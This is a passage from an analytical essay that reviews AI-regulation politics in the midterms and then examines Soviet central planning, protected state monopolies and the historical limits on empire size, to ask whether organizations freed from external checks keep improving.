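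NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the early results:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 | 10 |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's 85 percent success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, citing WIRED, reports that most of the group's candidates in competitive races lost. One was Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points.

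The fund's best-known success came in June, when Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary. Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as the fund spent opposing him, so money alone did not decide the race. His defeat may have discouraged other politicians from writing similar laws, but it also mobilized supporters of regulation. Brockman dropped a plan to donate another $25 million after OpenAI employees protested.

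Voters had meanwhile turned against the industry. Two-thirds said in an exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) describes Democrats who won in several states after campaigning against data centers. The election was also a broad swing against the president's party, so we cannot tell how many of these candidates would have won without the issue. The results still fit Peltzman's amendment. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, and he then supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

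Public anger does not easily become federal law. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block one, and the president can veto whatever passes. This makes lobbying against new rules much easier for a company than lobbying for them. Local voters face fewer obstacles, and 43 cities voted to restrict data center construction. These votes limit the physical growth of AI companies more directly than anything in the accord, at least until the companies find other places to build.

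## Soviet planning and protected state monopolies

Firms in market economies face rivals, courts, investors and voters. From about 1930, the Soviet state faced almost no such opposition at home. It owned nearly all industry and banned private competitors, and no court or election could stop it from expanding. Workers could usually move between factories, though quitting without permission was a crime from 1940 to 1956. But the state owned the new factory too, and it did not tolerate strikes.

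We can treat the Soviet economy as one organization with more than 100 million workers and its factories as divisions, so conflicts between planners and factories count as internal. If domestic checks are the main limit on organizations, this one should have kept growing and improving. The test is imperfect because the state still had military rivals abroad.

### Balancing a plan

Gosplan, the state planning committee in Moscow, drew up a balance sheet for each important product, with its sources on one side and its uses on the other. If the two sides didn't match, officials changed the targets. But changing one sheet unbalanced others.

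Suppose an economy makes only steel and coal. A ton of steel takes 0.8 tons of coal, and a ton of coal takes 0.25 tons of steel. Other users need 60 million tons of steel and 80 million tons of coal. A plan for 100 million tons of steel and 160 million tons of coal balances exactly. Then the government decides that it wants 20 million more tons of steel for tractors:

| Round | Steel target (million tons) | Coal target (million tons) | Reason for the change |
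|---|---|---|---|
| Old plan | 100 | 160 | |
| 1 | 120 | 160 | Tractor makers need 20 more of steel |
| 2 | 120 | 176 | Steel mills need coal to make it |
| 3 | 124 | 176 | Mines need steel to dig the extra coal |
| 4 | 124 | 179.2 | Mills need coal again |
| 5 | 124.8 | 179.2 | Mines need steel again |
| Balance | 125 | 180 | |

If the planners stop after the first round, the mills will use 96 million tons of coal, leaving households and other users with 64 million instead of the 80 million they were promised.

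Manove and Weitzman (1978), in *Aggregation for Material Balances*, wrote this procedure as

Xₜ = A·Xₜ₋₁ + D,

where *X* is the list of targets, *D* is what final users need, and *A* records how much of each product the others use up. The targets always approach a balance if the economy can produce more than it consumes in production. Manove and Weitzman tried the procedure on 1966 Soviet data for 19 industries, starting from targets with random errors. The imbalance fell to 22 percent of its original size after one round, 3.5 percent after two and less than 1 percent after three.

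Planners could manage the arithmetic when they treated all machinery as one product. But a factory needs a particular machine, and planning in that detail would have meant balancing at least hundreds of thousands of items. According to P2P Foundation's *Material Balance Planning in the Central Planning System of the Soviet Union*, Gosplan balanced 1,943 items in 1973, which covered about 70 percent of industrial production.

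Herbert Levine, an American economist who studied Soviet supply planning in the 1950s, found that officials rarely had time for many rounds of balancing. They often closed a gap by telling factories to make the same output from fewer inputs. According to Lin's *Material Balances*, when shortages appeared anyway, planners cut supplies to low-priority industries, mostly those that served consumers, instead of changing prices. Managers protected themselves by ordering more than they needed and reporting less capacity than they had, so many figures in the balance sheets were wrong before planners began balancing them.

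### The calculation debate

A plan can balance and still be wasteful. Suppose planners could build a railway through a mountain, which uses more steel, or around it, which uses more labor. A balance sheet shows whether there is enough steel for the tunnel, but not whether the steel would be more useful elsewhere.

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that a socialist economy could not answer such questions. In a market, an engineer can add up the prices of steel and labor for each route. Those prices exist because owners bid against one another for the steel. If the state owns all the steel, nobody bids, so planners have no meaningful prices for comparing the two routes.

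Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set the prices itself. It would tell managers to treat the prices as fixed and produce as cheaply as they could. The board would then raise the price of anything that ran short and lower the price of anything that piled up. It could find workable prices by trial and error, much as a market does.

Friedrich Hayek argued in a 1945 article that much economic knowledge consists of passing details that never reach a statistical office, such as a ship about to sail half empty. Prices let people respond to such details without knowing them. When a source of tin dries up, the price rises and people use less tin, whether or not they know why. By his argument, a planning board that revised millions of prices every few months would always be behind.

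Lange's answer works better against Mises than against Hayek. He showed that useful prices could exist without private owners, but he assumed that managers already knew the cheapest methods and would use them.

### Computing the best plan

By the 1960s Lange believed that computers could solve the planners' equations faster than a market could. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had already developed linear programming, a method for finding the plan that yields the largest weighted total of outputs from limited inputs.

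Cosma Shalizi's *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) estimates how much computing it would take to plan the Soviet economy. With the best general methods, the number of steps grows roughly as *n*^3.5, where *n* is the number of quantities to be decided. The Soviet economy had about 12 million distinct products in 1983, and Shalizi, a statistician, generously assumed that a computer could solve a problem of that size in one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to a customer in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same coat in each place as a different product. With a thousand places, *n* is a thousand times larger and the computation takes about 30 billion times as long, or roughly a thousand years.

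Shalizi considered several shortcuts. Accepting an approximate answer saves very little time. Computing only the prices, as Lange might have wished, is as hard as computing the whole plan. Splitting the economy into separate problems would be fast, but every industry draws on the same workers. If the planners ignored those connections, many small units would each plan without regard for the others, which he points out looks very much like a market full of firms.

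The thousand years is a worst-case estimate. Real economies may be easier to plan, since a shoe factory, for example, uses only a tiny fraction of those 12 million products. Computers a thousand times faster would cut the computing time to a year. Real markets are not optimal either, so a planned economy could compete with them without finding the best plan.

The exponent matters more for internal ceilings. If two equally large firms merge and plan everything jointly, they need 2^3.5, or about 11, times as much computing as one of them did, more than five times their combined total before the merger. This increase doesn't depend on having human staff, so faster computers or AI could raise the ceiling but would not remove it.

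Shalizi also raises two problems that no amount of computing solves. First, someone has to decide how many towels a diaper is worth before the computer can maximize anything. A firm can use profit for this, but planners who set all the prices cannot, because they would be choosing what counts as profit. Second, people lie to planners about what they have and what they can do.

### Soft budgets and rising targets

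Even a perfect planner would have depended on managers who had reasons to waste inputs and hide what their factories could do.

The Hungarian economist János Kornai observed that socialist firms rarely closed when they lost money, because the state rescued them with subsidies, tax relief or new loans. He called this a soft budget constraint, the expectation that someone else will cover losses. Suppose a machine costs 10 million rubles and will save a factory 6 million over its lifetime. A manager who has to cover the loss will not buy it, but one who expects a rescue may as well order it in case it proves useful. If most managers do this, machines will be scarce no matter how many the economy makes.

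Refusing to rescue firms is harder than it sounds, for a reason Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin explained in 1995. Suppose the state spends 10 million rubles on a mine that turns out badly, and another 10 million would finish the mine and yield ore worth 13 million. The whole project would lose 7 million, but the first 10 million is already gone, so finishing gains 3 million. Managers can predict that the state will pay to finish, so they have little reason to avoid bad projects. The state cannot credibly promise to stop funding failing mines, just as Williamson's head office could not credibly promise to leave successful divisions alone.

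Success brought a different problem, known as the ratchet effect. Planners looked at a factory's output this year when they set its target for next year. Martin Weitzman, in a 1980 model, worked out what this does to a manager's bonus. If *b* is the bonus for each extra ton above the target, λ is the share of the gap between target and output that planners close each year, and *r* is the rate at which the manager discounts future income, an extra ton is really worth

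b·r/(r + λ).

Suppose a manager earns a bonus of 60 rubles for each ton above his target, and planners close half the gap between target and output each year. An extra ton this year raises next year's target by half a ton, the following year's by a quarter, and so on. The increases add up to one ton, so he eventually gives back the whole bonus. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the later losses are equivalent to losing 50 rubles today, so he gains only 10. He would do better to produce slightly more than his target and conceal how much more he could produce.

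A manager who expects a new post next year can take the bonus and leave the higher target to his successor. The ratchet effect is therefore weaker when managers are moved often, but they also have less reason to look after the machines.

New methods were especially unattractive to managers. Allen (2001), in *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy*, summarizes the reasons given by Joseph Berliner, an American specialist on Soviet management. Switching to a new process slowed production for a while, which endangered that year's bonus. Prices for improved products passed most of the benefit to the customer. Separate institutes did the research, and factories often could not use their designs. Firms with their own researchers had reason to move them to ordinary production, as the maker of two-thirds of the country's oil-field equipment did during Leonid Brezhnev's oil and gas drives.

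Allen thinks Berliner overstated the problem. Soviet cement plants, for example, ran many of their own experiments and improved their kilns. This suggests that the incentives discouraged innovation without stopping it, though one industry isn't enough to refute the general argument.

### Fast growth, then stagnation

Soviet growth was rapid for four decades, apart from the war years. Allen reports these annual percentages:

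| Period | Output | Labor | Capital | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1928–40 | 5.8 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 1.7 |
| 1950–60 | 5.7 | 1.2 | 9.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960–70 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| 1970–75 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| 1975–80 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 6.8 | −0.4 |
| 1980–85 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6.3 | −0.5 |

Productivity growth here means output growth that is not explained by growth in labor, capital and land. It is the closest of these measures to self-improvement, and it never accelerated, even in the best years.

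Allen considers the Soviet economy arguably the second most successful in the world between 1928 and 1970, after Japan's. In 1928 the country had few machines and many peasants with little useful work to do. The state put a growing share of its steel and machinery into making more steel and machinery.

He simulated the economy under other policies. With the investment pattern of the 1920s and factories that hired only when it was profitable, industry and other nonagricultural sectors would have had a capital stock of 163 billion rubles in 1939. Shifting investment to heavy industry raises this to 259 billion, and adding soft budgets raises it to 318 billion. Forcing peasants onto collective farms, which led to a famine that killed millions, adds only another 8 percent.

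Soft budgets helped by letting factories hire peasants who added little to the harvest. Suppose a peasant adds 10 rubles a month on the farm but could make 80 rubles' worth of goods in a factory, at a wage of 100. A factory that has to cover its costs will not hire him, but one with a soft budget will, and the economy gains 70 rubles a month. Once everyone has a job, soft budgets draw workers away from places where they would produce more.

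Allen's complete simulation comes within 0.2 percent of the actual capital stock in 1939. This match is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because he built the model to represent that economy. His figures for policies the state did not choose are much less certain.

### Why did growth slow down?

The idea that planning was bad at innovation cannot by itself explain why Soviet productivity growth stopped around 1970, because research institutes and bonus schemes did not change much then.

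Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, found that Soviet growth between 1960 and 1989 was the worst in the world after accounting for investment and education. They argued that productivity had grown at a steady rate and attributed the poor growth to diminishing returns to capital. Their explanation depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily an economy can use machines in place of workers. Weitzman estimated it at 0.4 in 1970. With his figures, doubling the capital stock with the same workforce raises output by 43 percent the first time, 21 percent the second and 9 percent the third. Adding more capital alone never quite doubles output. With an elasticity of 1 and the same starting point, every doubling of capital adds 56 percent.

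An elasticity below 1 would put a clear internal ceiling on growth through investment alone, but the estimate is fragile. *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited* (Beare 2008) found an error in the econometrics that changed the results substantially. According to Saul's seminar slides, *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?* (2017), the correction raises the elasticity from 0.37 to 0.75 and makes technical progress fall from 2.9 percent a year in the 1950s to slightly below zero in the 1980s. *Reply to Brendan Beare* (Easterly and Fischer 2008) accepted the criticism but still found a low elasticity in a modified model. Saul got 0.69 just by using different data for output and labor. The estimates vary too much for us to rely on an explanation that depends so heavily on them.

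Allen thinks the low elasticity is an illusion. If money goes into projects that produce little, the data will look as though machines cannot replace workers. The Soviet Union and Japan both invested more than a third of their output in 1989. Japan had a lower income than the Soviet Union in 1950, but by 1989 its output per person was about two and a half times as high.

He gives many examples of such projects. From the 1960s, planners shifted investment from building new factories to modernizing old ones, although official studies found that expanding an old steelworks cost 55 percent more than building the same capacity on a new site. Plants in the Russian Republic that received this money in the early 1970s ended up with 18 percent more workers. Planners also insisted on self-sufficiency in raw materials and went deeper into Siberia to get them. Between 1975 and 1985, the coal industry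 increased its capital by 62 percent and its workforce by a quarter, but output rose only 4 percent.

Saving energy would have been cheaper than extracting more. By 1988 the Soviet Union used more than twice as much energy per dollar of output as the rich market economies. Planners knew this and encouraged conservation, but most farms, homes and factories had no energy meters. Higher prices didn't help much either, because firms with soft budgets could pay them instead of using less.

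Allen concludes that managers carried out the plans and that the plans themselves were bad. His evidence doesn't entirely support this, because managers could use modernization money to hoard workers. Planners had no reliable way to check how many workers a plant needed, so this was a principal-agent problem as well as a mistake by the planners. But Allen is probably right that the planners' task had changed. In the 1930s they could achieve a lot by copying foreign factories and staffing them with peasants. By 1970 they had to decide which factories to close and which products to replace, which required much better information. This fits Kaldor's argument that coordination limits an organization when conditions change.

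### The rival that remained

Military competition with the United States may explain part of the slowdown. Defense spending rose from 12 percent of Soviet output in the late 1960s to 16 percent in the early 1980s. Allen thinks the spending itself mattered less than the scientists and engineers it took from civilian industry. If the arms race caused the whole fall in productivity growth, it would account for more than half of the slowdown. Easterly and Fischer, however, found only a modest effect from defense spending.

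The same rivalry also forced Soviet weapons makers to improve. Military inspectors could reject faulty goods, which ordinary customers could seldom do during shortages, and Soviet ministries could not lower the standard set by American aircraft. Although the defense industry was part of the same planned economy, it was much better than civilian industry at developing new products. When the gas industry needed large compressors for its pipelines, its most successful model used a converted jet engine.

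The comparison favors the weapons makers too much because they also got the best engineers and materials. It still suggests that a planned organization can improve when something outside it exposes its failures.

### Protected monopolies elsewhere

Many market economies also had state firms that the law shielded from rivals. In *From State to Market* (2001), William Megginson and Jeffry Netter reviewed research on what happened when governments sold such firms. They concluded that private firms are generally more efficient and profitable than comparable state firms, and that firms usually perform better after a sale.

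Governments tend to sell their healthiest firms first, though, which makes privatization look better than it is. They also often let in competitors around the same time, so it can be hard to separate the effect of new ownership from the effect of competition.

American power plants allow a cleaner comparison. Until the 1990s, regulators usually set a utility's prices to cover its costs plus a fair return. A utility that cut its costs could keep the savings only until the next price review, much as a Soviet manager benefited from a good year only until the next target was set. In the 1990s, some states began to replace this system with wholesale electricity markets. *Do Markets Reduce Costs?* (Kira Fabrizio, Nancy Rose and Catherine Wolfram, 2007) compares plants in those states with plants elsewhere.

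Investor-owned plants in the restructuring states cut their labor use and nonfuel spending per unit of electricity, relative to similar plants in other states. Publicly owned plants, which the reforms mostly left alone, improved least. The gains were modest, and there was little sign that plants burned fuel more efficiently. States with high electricity prices were also more likely to restructure, and their plants may have had more waste to cut. But the plants improved without being broken up or made smaller. As in the iron mines, the prospect of competition seems to have been enough to remove some slack.

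State ownership doesn't always lead to poor performance. Canada had two national railways, one owned by the state and the other by private shareholders. In a 1980 study, Douglas Caves and Laurits Christensen compared the railways' productivity from 1956 to 1975. The state railway started out less productive but caught up, and Caves and Christensen concluded that competition had overcome any tendency of state ownership to cause inefficiency.

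The South Korean steelmaker POSCO is a harder case for the view that competition is essential. The government founded it in 1968, and for decades it was the country's only large producer of steel from iron ore. Yet it became one of the world's lowest-cost steelmakers while still under state control. POSCO did sell some of its steel abroad, and its customers included shipbuilders and car makers that had to compete in export markets. It could therefore compare itself with foreign producers even though it faced little competition at home. One success isn't enough to show how often this works, but it does show that a protected state monopoly doesn't have to stagnate.

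### Size or missing feedback?

The Soviet economy employed more than a hundred times as many people as any American business at the time of Canbäck's study, so an organization can grow far larger than any firm without collapsing from control loss. But the Soviet economy did not have to make a profit or keep its customers, and the state could use force against people who wanted to leave. A firm without those advantages might reach its limit at a much smaller size.

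Removing external checks did not allow the Soviet economy to improve itself faster and faster. Its rate of improvement had a much lower limit. Productivity growth stopped even though no domestic opponent was holding the economy back, and military rivalry probably explains only part of why it stopped.

Smaller planned economies help separate the effect of size from the effect of missing feedback. Czechoslovakia, with about 15 million people, was roughly as rich as neighboring Austria before the Second World War but had fallen far behind by 1989. East Germany was about the same size and also fell far behind West Germany. If the main problem was that the Soviet Union was too large to manage, these countries should have done much better. Soviet control and the loss of Western trade hurt them too, so the comparison is imperfect, but together with the evidence from the power plants it suggests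 that missing feedback did more damage than size.

Organizations can also lose feedback as they grow. The economist Murray Rothbard extended Mises's argument to private firms in 1962. A carmaker that produces its own tires can check whether it does so cheaply by comparing its costs with what other companies charge. If it buys every tire company, it loses that comparison. A firm that kept expanding would know less and less about what its own activities were worth, even if it had excellent managers and nobody opposed it.

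Rothbard's limit depends more on an organization's share of the economy than on its number of employees, since a huge firm in a much larger market can still refer to market prices. Even the Soviet bloc countries based the prices they charged one another on those of the capitalist world market.

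## Limits on the size of empires

The Soviet state still had foreign rivals even when it faced almost no opposition at home. Most empires were in a similar position. No court or regulator could break up Rome or block the Mongols' conquests. If empires had no internal limits, each should have kept growing until other states stopped it.

Revolts are hard to classify as internal limits or external checks. A governor who declares independence is an internal problem, because he is supposed to work for the emperor, while a conquered people fighting to get its country back acts more like an external check. The two kinds of revolt often happen together, since a rebellious governor needs local support.

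### Power weakens with distance

In *Conflict and Defense* (1962), the economist Kenneth Boulding described a "loss-of-strength gradient", the rate at which a state's power falls with distance from its home base. Soldiers far from home need supplies, and the people who bring the supplies also need food. A state can therefore be stronger than its neighbor overall and still lose a war on the neighbor's territory.

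In *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, Bennett (2022) built this idea into a computer model of Europe, Asia and North Africa between 1500 BC and AD 1500. In the model, one supply officer can support between one and three warriors per 100 kilometers, and the supply officers need supply officers of their own. In a simplified version of this rule, if each officer supports one warrior, half the army can fight at 100 kilometers, a quarter at 200 and about 3 percent at 500. A state with 100,000 men could then put about 3,000 warriors on a border 500 kilometers away, or about 24,000 if each officer supports three warriors.

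These losses compound with distance, much as control loss compounds with each level of a firm, so a modest improvement in supply can greatly extend an army's reach. If each officer supports two warriors instead of one, the distance at which 10,000 of the 100,000 men can still fight rises from about 330 kilometers to 570, which nearly triples the area within reach. Bennett suggests that the number of warriors per officer roughly doubled after 600 BC, when much larger empires appeared. But he inferred this from the size of the empires, so it is not independent evidence that supply had limited earlier ones.

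### How long it takes to answer a revolt

Distance also delays news and orders. Suppose a governor rebels 1,300 kilometers from the capital, and soldiers march 25 kilometers a day. To deal with the revolt, the emperor can send an army from the capital or send orders to a garrison on the road to the capital, 200 kilometers from the rebels.

A messenger on foot might cover 40 kilometers a day. *Size and duration of empires* (Taagepera, 1978) estimates that a rider without relay stations could cover 100 at most. Where fresh horses and riders waited along the road, we can assume that a message traveled 250 kilometers a day.

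| How messages travel | News reaches the capital | Army from the capital arrives | Garrison arrives on the capital's orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| On foot | day 33 | day 85 | day 68 |
| Horse without relays | day 13 | day 65 | day 32 |
| Relay horses | day 5 | day 57 | day 18 |
| Telegraph | same day | day 52 | day 8 |

Even with a telegraph, an army from the capital takes more than seven weeks to arrive, because the soldiers still have to walk. Faster messages help much more if troops are already in the provinces. But then the emperor has to trust the garrison's commander, who may join the revolt or start one of his own. The emperor could save time by letting commanders act without orders, but this makes them even harder to control. The East India Company's directors had this problem with their officials in India.

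Rein Taagepera, a political scientist, thinks the earliest empires had no reliable way to give a governor power and later take it back. Governors who were not closely supervised tended to become independent princes. Before about 700 BC, no empire in his data covered more than 1.3 million square kilometers. A circular empire of that size has a radius of about 650 kilometers, or roughly a week's ride. He concluded that control from the capital faded beyond that distance.

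The week is only a rough estimate. Egypt, the largest state for much of this period, was a long strip along the Nile rather than a circle, and its messengers could use boats. But even an emperor with no foreign enemies would have had to wait for news and rely on distant governors.

### Three jumps in size

Taagepera measured the areas of the largest states of the past 5,000 years, mostly from maps in historical atlases. These are some of the largest at different times:

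| Date | Largest state | Area (million square kilometers) |
|---|---|---|
| 1450 BC | Egypt | 1.0 |
| 500 BC | Persia | 5.5 |
| AD 100 | Han China | 6.5 |
| 750 | Islamic Caliphate | 11 |
| 1200 | Jurchen state in northern China | 2.3 |
| 1300 | Mongol empire | 24 |
| 1800 | Russia | 17 |
| 1925 | British Empire | 34 |

Taagepera found three sudden increases in the size of empires, around 3000 BC, 600 BC and AD 1600. He linked the first to the growth of cities. In a later article, *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997), he attributed the second to better methods of governing at a distance. Persia gave its provincial governors considerable power without letting them become independent, partly by using relay stations to speed up messages. A few centuries later, China divided authority in each province among three officials who watched one another. Rulers also moved governors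 frequently.

It is hard to tell how much each method contributed. Persia's size corresponds to a distance of about 1,300 kilometers from center to border. If control still faded after a week, relay riders covering about 185 kilometers a day could explain the whole increase, even if supervision of governors had not improved. Taagepera also says that light cavalry had a crucial effect on the size of states in the Middle East around 600 BC. Cavalry reached China about 400 years later, but new methods of administration arrived at the same time, so the delay does not help separate their effects.

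The date of this jump is also less certain than it appears in the table. Taagepera lists the Medes, who came before the Persians, as ruling 3 million square kilometers in 600 BC. Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera’s Lists of Largest Empires* (2020) objects that we know only that they controlled part of the Zagros Mountains in Iran and could bully their neighbors. Removing the Medes would delay the jump by several decades, but the Persian empire would still be far larger than anything before it.

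The summary of Taagepera's 1978 article attributes the third jump in empire size to faster communication, but the article itself says the jump began with Europe's technological lead over the people it conquered. The technological lead fits the dates better. Russia grew from 6 million square kilometers in 1600 to 17 million in 1800, decades before the telegraph was in use. Britain later had the telegraph, radio and aircraft, and still lost most of its empire in the mid-twentieth century. Fast communication may help a government run a large empire, but it does not make people want to stay in the empire, and it can also help opponents organize.

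Area can also exaggerate how much empires grew, because much of the land in the largest ones was steppe, desert or tundra. To measure how concentrated power was, Taagepera calculated an "effective number" of states, which would be three if three equal states divided the world. By area, this number fell from around 600 in Persia's time to 24 in 1995. By population, it had already fallen to about five by AD 100 and has shown no lasting trend since, standing at 15 in 1995.

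Large states therefore came to cover more of the world's land without ruling a larger share of its people, though they governed many more people in total because the world's population had grown.

Taagepera's data also suggest that empires improved their methods slowly. He sees no basic difference between the technology and organizing skills of the Mongols and those of the Persians seventeen centuries earlier. This is his judgment, not a measurement, but we would expect the opposite if empires had been getting better at improving themselves.

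### When rivals combine

Balance-of-power theory predicts that states will join forces against any state that threatens to dominate them. The usual examples are the European coalitions against Louis XIV and Napoleon. If this happened everywhere, it would be a strong external check on empires and would not need a court to enforce it.

*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects studies of whether other state systems tended toward balance. The cases include Assyria, the Greek cities that faced Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas, and East Asia between 1300 and 1900. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) summarizes eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years and concludes that they contradict any theory in which state systems tend toward balance.

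States often tried to check a rising power, but they failed often enough that dominance by one state was a normal outcome. Assyria, Rome, the Maurya empire in India and Qin in China all overcame their rivals. Each threatened state had a reason to let the others do the fighting, and some expected to gain more by siding with the conqueror. It was also hard to tell early which state would become the main threat.

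The researchers did not choose these cases at random, and would-be conquerors whose neighbors stopped them early are easy to overlook. The studies are therefore better evidence that balancing can fail than of how often it does. The political scientist Daniel Nexon reaches a similar conclusion in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* after reviewing four books on the subject. He thinks the stronger versions of the theory are inconsistent with the evidence, though there is a case for keeping a weak one.

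Wohlforth and colleagues argue that a conqueror's success depends partly on how well it can administer what it conquers. Suppose a conqueror has 100,000 soldiers and six neighbors have 40,000 each. The neighbors could stop it with their combined 240,000, but it attacks them one at a time. If it can recruit 32,000 soldiers from each country it conquers, then, ignoring battle losses, it will have 164,000 after two conquests. The remaining four neighbors will have 160,000, so even a coalition of all four may be too late to stop it.

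If the conqueror can recruit nobody and has to leave 10,000 soldiers in each country, two conquests reduce its army to 80,000. The four remaining neighbors together have twice as many. Whether the external check works in this example depends on the conqueror's internal abilities, so we cannot determine what limited an empire from a list of wars and alliances alone.

### Qin, the Mongols and Europe after Rome

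Between 656 and 221 BC, China was divided into states that fought wars and formed alliances, much as European states did later. Hui (2005), in *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe*, asks why Qin conquered all its rivals by 221 BC when no European state did the same. From the 350s BC, Qin registered its population, conscripted peasants and replaced local nobles with appointed officials. These reforms let it draw on more of its people and wealth and govern the land it conquered. It also broke up opposing alliances with bribes and separate deals.

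About fifteen years later, revolts inside the empire destroyed the Qin dynasty, whose size the external check had failed to limit. The Han dynasty took over much of Qin's administration and eventually ruled an even larger area.

The Mongol empire is the best example of an empire that broke up without a rival of equal strength. Möngke, the last ruler whom the whole empire accepted, died in 1259. Two of his brothers claimed the throne and fought each other, and other branches of the family went to war in the west. The Mongols had an excellent system of relay riders, but their leaders disagreed about who had the right to give orders.

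Taagepera dates the autonomy of the Mongol Empire's western parts to 1260 and the empire's formal break-up to 1310. By his figures, the four main successor states covered 11, 6, 3.75 and 3.5 million square kilometers. These add up to about 24 million, the same as the empire's area just before the break-up, so it split without losing much land to outsiders.

Outsiders did stop the Mongols in some places. The Mamluks of Egypt defeated a Mongol army in 1260, though their own state covered only about 2 million square kilometers. The Mongols in the east later conquered southern China. Family quarrels kept the empire from acting as one organization before they stopped its conquests, so its unity and its area had different limits.

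Rome ruled about 4.4 million square kilometers in the third century, but nobody rebuilt an empire of that kind in Europe. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel attributes much of this to weak governments. The kingdoms that replaced Rome in the west gradually lost its system of taxation, and kings rewarded their warriors with land, which gave the warriors their own income and made them less dependent on the king. Scheidel also points to Europe's mountains and peninsulas, and to its distance from the Eurasian steppe, the grassland where horse nomads lived.

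Charlemagne came closest to restoring the western empire, but he ruled only about 1.2 million square kilometers when he died in 814. His grandsons divided it in 843, and the largest part covered less than a third of that area. Frankish rulers customarily divided their lands among their heirs, and local nobles had become powerful, but no coalition of foreign states forced the division.

Coalitions mattered more in later centuries, when Europe had several strong states that could resist the Habsburgs and then France. Internal weakness probably divided Europe first, and coalitions then helped keep it divided. Scheidel argues that because no state absorbed the others, they kept competing, and that this long competition helped Europe's economy develop faster. But other divided regions did not industrialize first, so competition between states was at most part of the cause.

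### Threats that make empires larger

An external threat can also make an empire larger. In *A theory for formation of large empires*, Turchin (2009) counts more than sixty empires that covered at least a million square kilometers at their peak between 3000 BC and AD 1800. He argues that farmers and nomads drove each other to form larger states. When mounted nomads raided farming communities, the farmers had a reason to unite and build a bigger army. The nomads then had to unite to keep raiding or extorting a much stronger opponent, which put more pressure on the farmers.

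A related test, summarized on Turchin's website beside *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe*, found that over 90 percent of the largest historical empires arose in regions classified as steppe frontiers. This fits his theory, but the pattern could have other causes. Open grassland is easy for cavalry to cross, and conquering it adds a lot of area but few people to govern. But Rome became very large without starting on a steppe frontier.

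Bennett tested the idea by adding nomads to his model. In an earlier version, he had assumed that every farming state's army became twice as efficient in 700 BC, and the model failed to produce several of the very large empires that existed. When pressure from the nomads instead spread gradually across the steppe, the model reproduced the growth of empires after 600 BC much better. This supports Turchin's argument, although Bennett chose when and where cavalry first appeared, and several other details, to match the historical record.

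In Bennett's simulations, about 30 percent of states fell because of internal crises and the rest fell to rivals, but all the largest states collapsed internally. States collapse internally because the warrior class keeps growing after expansion stops. When income can no longer support all the warriors, they split into factions and fight a civil war. A small state usually loses to a neighbor before this happens, while a very large one may have no neighbor strong enough to defeat it.

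That result depends heavily on the model's rules. A civil war starts automatically when the number of warriors in any region reaches 85 percent of what the region can support, so a state that has stopped expanding will sooner or later break up unless a rival conquers it first. The Mongols' huge empire also collapsed internally, but it split over the succession while it was still conquering land.

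If Turchin is right, removing a rival can lower the internal limit on an empire's size. Groups that cooperate against raiders may see less reason to pay taxes to a distant capital once the raids stop.

### Do old empires become fragile?

Taagepera found that the median large state spent 130 years at more than half of its peak size, and that this duration had not changed over 5,000 years. Whatever allowed empires to become larger did not make them last longer. States that grew slowly tended to last somewhat longer than those that grew quickly, but the connection was weak.

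Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found an average lifespan of about 220 years in Taagepera's data on 41 ancient empires. The risk of collapse did not depend on age and was about 1 in 220 each year, whether an empire had lasted thirty years or 300. Arbesman compares this with the lifespans of species and firms. The risk for listed companies also hardly depends on age, but at about 7 percent a year it is some fifteen times higher.

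Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, found the same pattern among 168 empires, with a longer average lifespan of 298 years. His data passed a statistical test for constant risk, but the test was easier to pass because he had estimated the average from the same data.

*The vulnerability of aging states*, a 2023 study led by Marten Scheffer, found instead that the risk of collapse rose during a state's first 200 years and then leveled off. The study covered 324 premodern states, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). Tim Kohler, an archeologist and co-author of the study, says that droughts and other disasters are often just triggers, and that their effect depends on what is happening inside the society.

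The larger sample makes Scheffer's result somewhat more convincing than Arbesman's, but all these studies depend on how researchers decide when a state has ended. Ciliberti's data list the Roman Empire as a single entity that lasted just over a thousand years, and the Byzantine Empire as another, but list every Chinese dynasty as a separate empire. Many of the same institutions continued under a new ruling family when Han replaced Qin, so counting that change as the death of a state is a bit like counting a company as dead because someone bought it.

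A constant risk of collapse would not show that external causes were responsible either. Ciliberti found that empires lasting less than three centuries usually collapsed without shrinking first, and he suspects that rare shocks such as invasions or climate crises were the cause. But a disputed succession can also destroy an empire suddenly, as it did with the Mongols. Ciliberti measured size by counting how many modern countries an empire covered, so his data would not show a government losing control of its own army.

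He also modeled the average empire's growth with the equation

dX/dt = α·X·(1 − γ·X),

where *X* is the empire's size, α is its growth rate when it is small, and γ is the strength of pressure from neighbors. Growth stops when *X* reaches 1/γ. The equation fits the expansion phase well, but it would look exactly the same if γ measured the difficulty of governing distant provinces. As with the growth curves for companies, a good fit does not tell us whether the limit was internal or external.

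### How empires differ from firms

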